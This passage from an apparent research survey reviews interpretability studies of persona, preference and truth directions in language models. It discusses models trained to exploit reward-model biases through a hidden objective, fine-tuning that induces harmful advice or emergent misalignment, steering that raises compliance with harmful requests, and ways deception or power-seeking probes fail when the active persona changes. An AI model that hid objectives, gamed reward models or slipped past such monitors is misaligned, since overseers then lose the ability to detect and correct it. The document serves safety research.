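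The comparison assumes that the vectors mean the same thing in both versions of the model, and the shift may reflect the tone of the replies the model was about to give. Even so, it suggests that a direction can respond to stories about anyone and also help researchers measure a disposition by comparing checkpoints.

### Documents about AI and a trained objective

The emotion stories were mostly about people. The closest case for facts about AI is a model whose makers deliberately gave it a disposition. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 irrational biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit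 47 of these biases, and it also began to exploit the other five more often. It had apparently learned to do whatever reward models score highly according to its training data.

One sparse autoencoder feature was strongly active on the documents describing the biases. It was also active on a sentence saying that the assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors. In 96 of 100 everyday chats, the feature was active on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. It therefore responds to facts about AI as well as to the start of the model's own turn.

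Marks and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that the feature only detects talk about AI behavior. They found that an ordinary search tool, built on a small unrelated model, could retrieve the invented documents using the same sentence about concerning behaviors. But they also pointed out that looking for active features worked where the search failed, including on chats in which the model slipped chocolate into a recipe and on the opening marker by itself.

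That answers the objection that the feature merely matches words. But because the documents are about AI assistants, a model trained on them might associate their contents with its own turn even if it had never learned to exploit the biases. The checkpoint saved after training on the documents and before the later training can test this, because it exploited the biases about as rarely as the original model did. If the feature were already active on the opening marker in that checkpoint, its activity there would reflect the documents' content about assistants more than what the model had learned to do.

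Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B. They used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, and again found a feature that was active both on the documents and when the model exploited a bias, for instance by writing numbers with needless decimal places. In the original Llama, the same feature had responded mainly to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so a researcher who named it from those texts would have had little reason to watch it.

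### How models learn what an AI is

Models may use the same representations for fictional AIs and for themselves because they learn about AI long before they speak as one. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for when models begin to call themselves AIs. At each of many checkpoints, she asked a model ten questions about inner life in five framings, including a plain question and a story in which someone asks a chatbot, and collected 25 continuations of each.

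Pythia-410M is a small base model whose training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. The speaker claimed to be an AI in only 62 of its 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read those 62 and found that all were accidental. Given the prompt "Are you conscious?", the model tended to continue the text in the voice of a human, such as someone being interviewed.

The base version of OLMo 2 1B was trained on newer text that does include such transcripts. Across all its checkpoints, it claimed to be an AI 765 times, and 74% of those claims came in the story framing, which made up a fifth of the samples. Part of this concentration is due to the prompt, because the story framing sets up a chatbot's reply. But the model mentioned AIs in the third person in 29% of all its continuations, while it claimed to be one in only 0.8% of its answers to the plain question.

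Šekrst divided the number of continuations with first-person claims by the number with third-person mentions. The ratio was 0.008 for Pythia and 0.065 for the OLMo base model, and it rose to 1.95 after OLMo was trained as an assistant. The frequency of the phrase "as an AI language model" jumps similarly in the training text, from about 0.3 per billion tokens in the web text she used to approximate OLMo's pretraining data to more than 2,000 in the example conversations used to train the assistant.

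This suggests that a model first learns about AIs as characters and topics, and later learns to write as one. It probably learns the concept of a power-seeking AI in the same way, since pretraining text contains many killer robots. If so, a direction for that concept should respond to stories by default. Šekrst studied only the outputs of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, so her results don't show whether larger models use the same activations to write as an AI as they do to write about one.

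However, text about AI can change how a model behaves as an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, then asked each what it would do as an AI assistant in scenarios involving power-seeking, deception and similar misbehavior.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
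| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% |

After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned option in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a weaker effect. They made no difference on questions about scenarios they did not cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

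Stories without AI in them can have a similar influence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In other experiments, the Assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones.

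The third-person test should therefore include characters of this kind. A researcher who tested a power-seeking direction only on stories about robot uprisings might find low scores and conclude that the direction doesn't respond to fiction, even though it would have responded strongly to a story about a helpful office manager who gradually collects everyone's passwords.

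## Does a direction follow the character when the persona is changed?

In a persona swap, the researcher gives the model the same task several times, asks it to be a different character each time, and compares the scores. This changes who is speaking, whereas the third-person test changes whom the text is about. To test for power-seeking, the researcher could offer the model more control over a company's servers when it is playing the Assistant, a tyrant, and a monk who has given away all his possessions.

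If a direction represents power-seeking as a subject, its score should be about the same for all three characters, because the offer stays the same. If it tracks the character, its score should be highest for the tyrant. The same is true if it tracks what the text implies about the next speaker, because the instruction to be a tyrant also describes that speaker. If it reflects a lasting tendency of the network, its score should hardly change across the characters, since the same weights produce all three.

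Telling the model that it is a tyrant puts tyranny into the text, which may distort the comparison by raising the score of a direction that tracks only that topic. A careful swap therefore includes a control in which the model processes the same words without playing a tyrant.

### How choices become a preference score

Gilg and colleagues ran such a test on preferences. They collected 6,000 tasks, including everyday requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with something harmful. They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task, which is a number that says how strongly the model favors it. The utilities are the values of $\mu$ that best fit the choices under the formula

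$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being the model's choice, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 84% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model one task at a time, saved the activation at the token that closes the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility. For new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the utilities in Qwen-3.5-122B, higher than in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. When they left a whole topic out of training, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen.

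A probe could predict preferences well just by recognizing the kind of task, for example mathematics if the model likes mathematics. As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate network that summarizes a text's content and had no part in the choices. An early write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a very small encoder. After a reader objected that the comparison was unfair, the researchers switched to a much larger encoder, which predicted preferences far better. Its probe still did not match the probes on the two chat models, but it predicted well enough to be a serious baseline.

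### A character with opposite preferences

The most extreme character in the study was Damien Kross, a sadist who enjoys cruelty for its own sake and finds constructive work disgusting. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. For each request, they supplied a reply that carried it out and read the probe at the end. The table gives the average probe score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones.

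| Probe | As the Assistant | As Kross |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe reversed and the encoder's did not, although the encoder processed the same conversation, including the description of Kross. The encoder's gap shrank by about two thirds, so the wording explains some of the movement. Aura, a persona of an AI that believes it has experiences, also narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it.

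This reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the supplied reply. In Qwen at the end of the reply, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap narrowed but did not cross zero. Surprise may also have contributed, as it can with supplied answer letters, because a harmful reply is unexpected from the Assistant and a kind one is unexpected from Kross.

Other tests in the study avoid that problem by taking the activations before any reply. In one, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed a single sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. The task on that subject showed the largest change in score, out of 50 tasks, in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A probe that detected only the content of the task would have given it the same score with both versions of the biography.

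The researchers also measured Kross's own utilities from the choices Gemma made while playing him. These correlated with the Assistant's utilities at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have had about the same correlation with Kross's utilities. Instead, the Assistant's probe, applied to activations from Gemma as Kross, correlated with his utilities at +0.243.

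That is better than the baseline, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's preferences. The result also depends on the setup. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported −0.16 for the same character, using a neighboring layer, a slightly different token position and other tasks. In that setup, a probe trained on a different villain predicted Kross's preferences at 0.68, so his preferences could be read from the activations even though the Assistant's probe failed to predict them.

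The wider pattern is more convincing than the result for Kross. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the Assistant, and applied it to the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's preferences better than the old persona's utilities did, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

One of the seven was a strategist "consumed by the pursuit of influence and control", who judges every task by whether it brings power or makes someone a servant. Another was a slacker who wants to do whatever takes the least effort. To the extent that the probe transfers, a high score means leverage for the strategist and an early finish for the slacker. The probe then tracks something like what the character wants, rather than the concept of power or a tendency to seek it.

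The probes' scores only partly follow the character. Across 30 combinations of personas that left out the Assistant, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona Gemma was playing, and at 0.67 with those of the persona that had supplied the training data. A probe trained on the strategist would therefore still give higher scores to the strategist's kind of task when Gemma was playing the slacker. The researchers found no comparable bias toward the Assistant in particular, which is relevant to the debate about whether a single agent underlies the personas.

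### Steering the active character

The probe's direction also changes Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations over one task's tokens and subtracted it over the other's. Gemma then picked a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The Assistant's direction worked nearly as well on the other six personas, where it moved the probability of choosing a task by 0.90 on average.

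When the researchers steered open-ended answers instead, the effect depended on the persona. As Kross, Gemma became more evil, and an automated judge's rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9. As the Assistant, it stayed at the bottom of the scale, at 1.02, at every steering strength. A contrarian persona became more contrarian. This is what one would expect if the vector represents favoring something and the character determines what is favored.

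Steering may affect Kross partly by weakening refusals. In one transcript, unsteered Gemma declined to play him, calling itself a harmless AI assistant, but it played him when steered. Steering also raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to as much as 65%, without any evil persona in the prompt.

Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt a simpler explanation, that the vector represents obedience to the persona prompt. An obedient Kross should favor harmful tasks, and a more obedient one should sound more evil. But when they steered Kross toward a harmless task, Gemma chose it, although more obedience should have pushed it toward the harmful one. Steering also worked almost as well when they moved the description of Kross to an earlier turn. Finally, the probe tracked choices even when the prompt didn't settle them, as with a math problem about cheese for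 someone who loves math and hates cheese.

Their best evidence comes from eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters, such as sarcastic, loving or secretly malicious. A probe trained on the ordinary chat model predicted the preferences of all eleven better than the chat model's own utilities did, though the best layer was chosen separately for each character. These characters needed no persona prompt, so compliance with one cannot explain the result.

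They do not claim to have excluded every explanation of this kind. The vector might mark a task as the one to do next, whatever the reason. A commenter on the early write-up made a similar suggestion, that the vector might represent what the coming text is likely to be about. The reply was that the probe had learned from tasks shown one at a time, so the model had no choice to make. That addresses the concern about comparing options, but a model that reads a single request must still represent whether it is about to carry it out.

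### Where the preference result fails

The transfer almost disappeared when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to give it a sadistic persona. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task from a pair 78% of the time. The original model's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the original model's preferences at +0.05. Each probe worked well on its own version of the model, with correlations of 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the original.

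*Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that when narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious, it shifts the model along existing persona directions. If so, a trained sadist should resemble a prompted one, and the probe should have had some success. Gilg and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning installed preferences with a partly separate representation. But the transfer results they use for comparison came from prompted characters on Gemma, so both the model and the way of creating the character differed. The eleven Llama characters show that fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer.

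Steering failed on Qwen too. Its probe predicted preferences slightly better than Gemma's did, yet adding the probe's direction moved choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much larger vectors did not help. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also routes each token through only some of its parameters, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector.

Even in Gemma, the direction is not the only one that carries information about preferences. After the researchers removed it from the activations, a new probe trained on what remained predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well, although it generalized poorly to new topics. Gemma can also evidently choose without the original direction, even though the vector can influence its choices. Deleting the direction while Gemma was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, while deleting random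 directions changed more, up to a quarter of them.

### Probes trained under one persona

Gilg and colleagues see this as a warning for anyone who builds monitors. A developer has to train a deception probe on examples from some set of personas, usually the Assistant or the Assistant told to lie. If real deception comes from a persona unlike any of these, the probe's score could mean something else. A probe for power-seeking might rely partly on how the Assistant represents an offer of control, as something to avoid. In a character who wants control, that part of the score would fall when it should rise.

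One remedy is to train probes on several personas. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, probes trained on one persona had an average correlation of 0.49 on unfamiliar personas, compared with 0.71 for probes trained on four.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) build the probe from the personas themselves. For deception, they had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist, and answer ten questions about withholding information as each one. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per persona. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

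The first of these components separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the default Assistant lay near the honest group. This separation is unsurprising because the researchers chose two opposed groups of characters. As a harder test, they checked whether probes transfer between datasets. They reduced the activations for other datasets to scores on the first three components and trained probes on those scores. Most of these probes outperformed probes trained on the full activations when tested on datasets they had not been trained on, though some did worse on their own dataset. The same method also helped with sycophancy.

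Discarding most of the activation apparently removes some of the accidental differences between datasets. The score still does not measure the model's own honesty, because the components describe how characters differ when the model plays them. Mahadik and Skapars tested only two small Llama models, and they leave open whether the clusters they found correspond to real persona states or result from how they built the components.

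### The Assistant Axis

A monitor that knew which character was active could interpret a trait score better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B that measures how close the model is to its default character. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and paired each prompt with 240 questions, for 1,200 answers per role. A language model judged how fully each answer adopted the role.

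They averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. If $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average for the default Assistant and $v_k$ is the average for answers that fully adopt role $k$, the axis at a given layer is

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of roles the model fully adopted. This is a difference in means again, but with hundreds of characters on one side, so that the peculiarities of any one of them should mostly average out. It also closely matches the main way in which the role vectors differ from each other. Evaluators and consultants lie toward the Assistant's end in all three models, and bards, ghosts and tricksters lie toward the other.

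Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When asked its name in the role of a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, but under steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, the models' responses often became mystical and theatrical.

A fall in the score during a conversation is called persona drift. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about their own nature. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, so drift may partly be a response to what the user has just asked for.

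A model's persona may be less stable during longer coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in long sessions of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools over many steps, though it measured behavior rather than activations. Of the 23 models tested, from ten organizations, some changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

A model's distance from the Assistant is a poor guide to which character it has adopted. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and then, in the next turn, asked it a harmful question. The further the role was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

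A model playing a character may also keep many of the Assistant's features active. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B as the Assistant, as four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of stories. Features that produce the Assistant's habits, such as comforting the user or offering help, were active on average in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the characters' samples. They were almost always inactive in stories.

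The contrast with stories may be partly due to the prompts. Users expressed emotions in the Assistant and role-play conversations, but in the story condition they only asked for a story about someone who felt an emotion, so there was nobody to comfort. The overlap between the Assistant and the role-played characters does not have this problem, because many of the user messages were identical. Because of this overlap, a trait score that stays the same after a persona swap could reflect either Assistant habits that carry over into the role or a tendency of the whole network.

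### Reading a trait score together with the axis

A researcher can check whether a high power-seeking score came with a change of character by projecting the activations from the same answer onto both the trait direction and the Assistant Axis.

| Power-seeking score | Near the Assistant | Far from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High | A quiet grab of access, or a summary of a story about one | A villain, whether on request or through drift |
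| Low | Ordinary help | An angel or a harmless ghost |

The top left cell still contains two very different cases, and we need the third-person test to separate them. A result in the top right cell is some evidence that the character contributed to the score, but only if the two directions measure different things. Lu and colleagues found that the vector for being subversive pointed away from the Assistant, and a power-seeking vector might too.

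Suppose that the power-seeking direction $\hat t$ and the axis $\hat a$ both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.5. A text that moves 4 units away from the Assistant and changes in no other way will then gain 2 points of power-seeking, even if it is a ghost reciting poetry. The researcher can remove this overlap by using

$$t' = \hat t - (\hat t \cdot \hat a)\,\hat a$$

which is perpendicular to the axis, so that movement along the axis alone leaves the score unchanged. The correction has a cost. If the model really does become more power-hungry by leaving the Assistant behind, $t'$ discards part of that change, so it is worth reporting both scores.

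An intervention can supplement the two scores. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which adjusts the activations only when the score on the axis falls below a chosen level. On prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, capping cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without reducing performance on the benchmarks they tried. If capping also stopped a model from taking unneeded permissions, a change of character would probably be part of the reason the model took them.

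The axis cannot reveal a bad tendency that belongs to the Assistant itself. Its zero point and scale come from the model's own default answers, so if training had made the default character power-seeking, the model could take control of a server without moving along the axis. To detect such a tendency, researchers would have to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint. They can pass the new model's answers through the old network, which shows how the original model represents the text, or record the new network's activations as it writes them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) warns that a claim that a fine-tuned model has stayed near the Assistant Axis must specify which measurement it refers to.

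## Does playing a role change what a model represents as true?

A sadistic character's preferences aren't true or false, so researchers can only compare them with other characters' preferences, but they can check a character's factual claims against the truth. If a model playing Aristotle says that the Sun orbits the Earth, the claim is false, and the same model will say so when it answers as the Assistant. Researchers can therefore test whether the model's activations represent the claim as true or false while it plays Aristotle.

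Researchers usually measure what a model represents as true with a truth probe, a linear probe trained to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones. How well a probe generalizes can depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like this at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes from layers 4 to 10 separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. The early probes may have detected only whether a city and a country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false.

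*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for why a network trained to predict text would represent truth, even though nobody labels the text as true or false. A source that gets one fact wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong, so a model can predict the rest of a text better if it estimates early how reliable the text is. Joshi (2024) similarly proposes that models learn to recognize truthful and untruthful personas from features that their texts share. If truth directions arise this way, they partly describe the source of a text, and we should expect a change of character to affect them.

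### Conversations that reverse the score

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each one twice, with "Yes" and with "No" already filled in as its answer. They trained a probe on the activations at the answer word to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's output for answer $a$ to question $q$, then

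$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ the incorrect one. The margin is positive if correct answers score higher overall and negative if the order has reversed.

In a very short scripted conversation, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the model's next two answers were false. Incorrect answers then scored higher than correct ones along the direction for factuality, even on science questions that had not come up in the conversation. Scores along a direction for ethics reversed in the same way. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%.

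The model probably still kept track of the facts, because it needs the right answer to give the opposite one. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversations that is also the true answer, so the training data could not separate the two. They retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to rely on a signal that stays the same when the instructions change, and used this version in their later experiments.

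Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same problem and the same remedy in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. When they told Llama 3.3 70B to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", probes trained on ordinary facts separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the paper's kinds of truth and lying together worked well on every kind. Evidently some direction still separates true from false under the instruction, but training a probe on ordinary facts alone doesn't find it.

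Even the retrained probe reversed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the model's replies. The first was a published conversation in which another model discusses its own consciousness. The second was a script in which a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were then correct.

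| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The probe's margin changed in much the same way, staying positive for general facts and becoming negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the answer scored as correct on the consciousness questions is for the model to deny having conscious experiences, and philosophers have not settled whether that answer is true.

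The scores moved similarly whether Gemma read replies it had not written in the consciousness conversation or answered the same user messages freely. The 12B version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma took each side in turn, and its margin rose and fell with the position it was defending. Lampinen and colleagues attribute these reversals to role-play, since the model's role changed every few sentences and its knowledge of its own nature is unlikely to have changed that often. After the chakra reversal, the margin also moved partway back when the role changed abruptly: a user said that the conversation had been an evaluation and asked for a review, and the scripted reply criticized the earlier answers.

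### After a story

Lampinen and colleagues found that two science-fiction stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. They presented each story as the model's reply to a user who had asked for one. The scores on related questions hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. This suggests that a conversation about chakras doesn't change the scores only by filling the context with claims about chakras, because a story should then have a similar effect.

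This is evidence against the subject reading for this direction. The stories contained many false claims and, like the chakra conversation, were written in the model's own turn, yet the scores mostly held. The character reading explains the difference well, because the model answers as the Assistant again after finishing a story, but is still answering as the self-declared god in the chakra conversation.

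With only two stories, though, other explanations remain possible. The stories differed from the conversations in wording, in how directly they stated the disputed claims, and in whether the user seemed to take those claims seriously. A closer comparison would put the same sentences into a dialogue between two fictional characters. The researcher could then ask a character a question before the story ends and ask the Assistant the same question afterwards.

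### Historical characters and their mistakes

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different conclusion about role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character they collected 120 false statements the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 the character would have rejected ("era-false").

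Two false claims are that the luminiferous aether transmits light, which people in Darwin's time believed, and that the Sun orbits the Earth, which they did not. When a model plays Darwin, a probe that tracks only the facts should respond to the change of character in the same way for both claims, while a probe that follows the character should come to favor the aether claim.

The models took on the roles convincingly. When a system prompt described the character, Llama identified itself as that person every time it was asked. The prompt lowered the truth scores of nearly all statements, including true ones. Falsehoods believed in the character's era fell less than other falsehoods, but they did not rise into the range of true statements. At layer 56, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood grew by 0.86 on the probe's raw scale, and it grew in favor of the character's beliefs for all 15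 characters. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character produced a gap of 0.93. Role-play therefore affected the truth scores selectively, even though Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as shallow.

Only part of the selective effect comes from the particular character. In a third method, the researchers prompted Llama with 32 facts about a person's life, written as questions and answers, without naming the person. The gap was 0.88 when the facts matched the character, 0.67 when they came from the other characters' lives, and 0.33 when they were unrelated facts in the style of Wikipedia. In Qwen, only the matching facts produced a gap in the expected direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already reported that text with no bearing on a statement can noticeably shift its position on a truth direction. Researchers who compared a persona prompt only with an empty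 prompt would therefore mistake some of this general effect of added text for belief.

### Characters made by training

To compare models that had been trained in different ways, Sturgeon and colleagues put their scores on a common scale. If a statement has raw score $s$, and $\bar s_F$ and $\bar s_T$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements in the same model, the calibrated score is

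$$z = \frac{s - \bar s_F}{\bar s_T - \bar s_F}$$

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The lift is how much training raises $z$ for a set of false statements. Fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

The researchers compared three kinds of training. The first, persona fine-tuning, uses the 300 answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, is more thorough. The developer writes a short description of the character's voice and outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, and then trains it further on descriptions of itself written as the character. The third trains the model on a narrow set of bad examples, here mostly bad medical advice, and produces broad bad behavior, called emergent misalignment. For this third kind, the researchers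 tested falsehoods on 13 topics, including denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible.

They also tested how firmly the models held to the claims. They wrote a false claim as the model's own reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the first model stood by the claim. In a separate test, the user asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

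| Training | Movement of the truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The numbers in the first column are less comparable than they look. The paper calls +0.124 a lift in one place, but elsewhere gives the same number as the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. Layer 30 is also a questionable choice, because a probe trained on plain text was no better than chance at separating truths from falsehoods in Llama's chat format at layers 24 to 30, though it did separate them at layer 56. At layer 56, the gap was +0.201 for character training and close to zero for persona fine-tuning, so the two methods still rank in the same order.

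The +0.28 rise in truth score for emergent misalignment covers only the two topics about historical atrocities, while the 56% defense rate covers all 13 topics, including harmless ones such as capital cities. The misaligned models often defended falsehoods even on the harmless topics, where the truth score barely changed, so a model's willingness to defend a claim isn't a reliable sign that its truth score has changed. The rise is fairly robust, because it was larger when the misaligned model was scored with the original model's probe. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between the character and the misaligned model, because a character trained on as many examples defended 3% of its false beliefs, compared with 46% for the misaligned model.

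A retraction can also be part of the performance. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published with their results, the model fine-tuned to play Darwin was challenged about the aether and replied that he was no physicist and that the matter was "quite beyond my competence". They take such answers to show weak commitment to the belief. But their instructions for Darwin described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a model that was only playing the role well might have said the same. When the misaligned model was challenged about its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of the cities was reasonable, it repeated the claim.

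Their interpretation has some independent support, because the probe score helps predict which of the fine-tuned characters' claims the model will defend. The rate at which the model defended claims rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above it.

The challenge test comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false facts. Given a persuasive system prompt, the model used a false fact in practical tasks, such as writing code for an oven that bakes at the wrong temperature, but often abandoned it under pressure. Training on tens of thousands of invented documents produced beliefs that usually survived pressure, except when the claims were very implausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems,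 yet correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Testing the model only on physics problems would have led to the conclusion that it believed the law.

Training can also attach a falsehood to a character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a claim that is false. For most of the harmless claims, the model acted on the falsehood more often when the system prompt called it Qwen3 rather than Claude. The effect was weaker for harmful claims, and it disappeared when the documents were placed in the conversation instead of being used for training. The authors did not examine activations, and they note that the model might have treated the prompt as an instruction to act like Qwen3.

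One of the 13 topics in the emergent-misalignment tests is close to power-seeking. It includes the statement that AI systems should seize control of nuclear weapons when beneficial. Sturgeon and colleagues found a lift of +0.12 for this topic in Llama, +0.03 in Qwen 2.5 14B and −0.10 in Qwen 3 8B. The change is not consistent across models, and it is unclear what a consistent change would mean. The statement is a moral claim, so a higher score might reflect approval rather than a belief about the facts, and neither would show that the model would take control if it could.

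### Why the two studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers switched places, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that the characters' false beliefs stayed on the false side. In both studies, though, scores moved toward what the character would say. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in measurement.

Suppose a correct answer scores 0.55 on the calibrated scale and an incorrect one scores 0.45. If a conversation lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the margin reverses, and a paper could fairly call the change dramatic. Yet the incorrect answer's score rises by only 0.1, which is less than the increase from emergent misalignment. Lampinen and colleagues did not calibrate their scores against ordinary facts, so we can't tell how large their reversals would be on the calibrated scale.

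The probes also read different positions. In the Gemma experiments they read the answer word in the model's turn, where the character is speaking, while in the historical experiments they read the last token of a statement in the user's turn, where the character is listening. Emotion vectors represent the current speaker's feelings separately from the other party's. If truth works similarly, the activations on a user's remark about the aether would reveal little about Darwin's opinion. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's turn. This weakens the difference in position as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a statement copied into the model's turn is still different from an answer to a question.

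Whether playing a role changes what a model represents as true probably depends on the subject matter. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave models a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They trained truth probes without any persona and read them at the end of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes still classified ordinary facts with high accuracy under both personas, but their outputs on disputed political claims changed with the persona. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, a linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona, and well below 50% with the conservative one.

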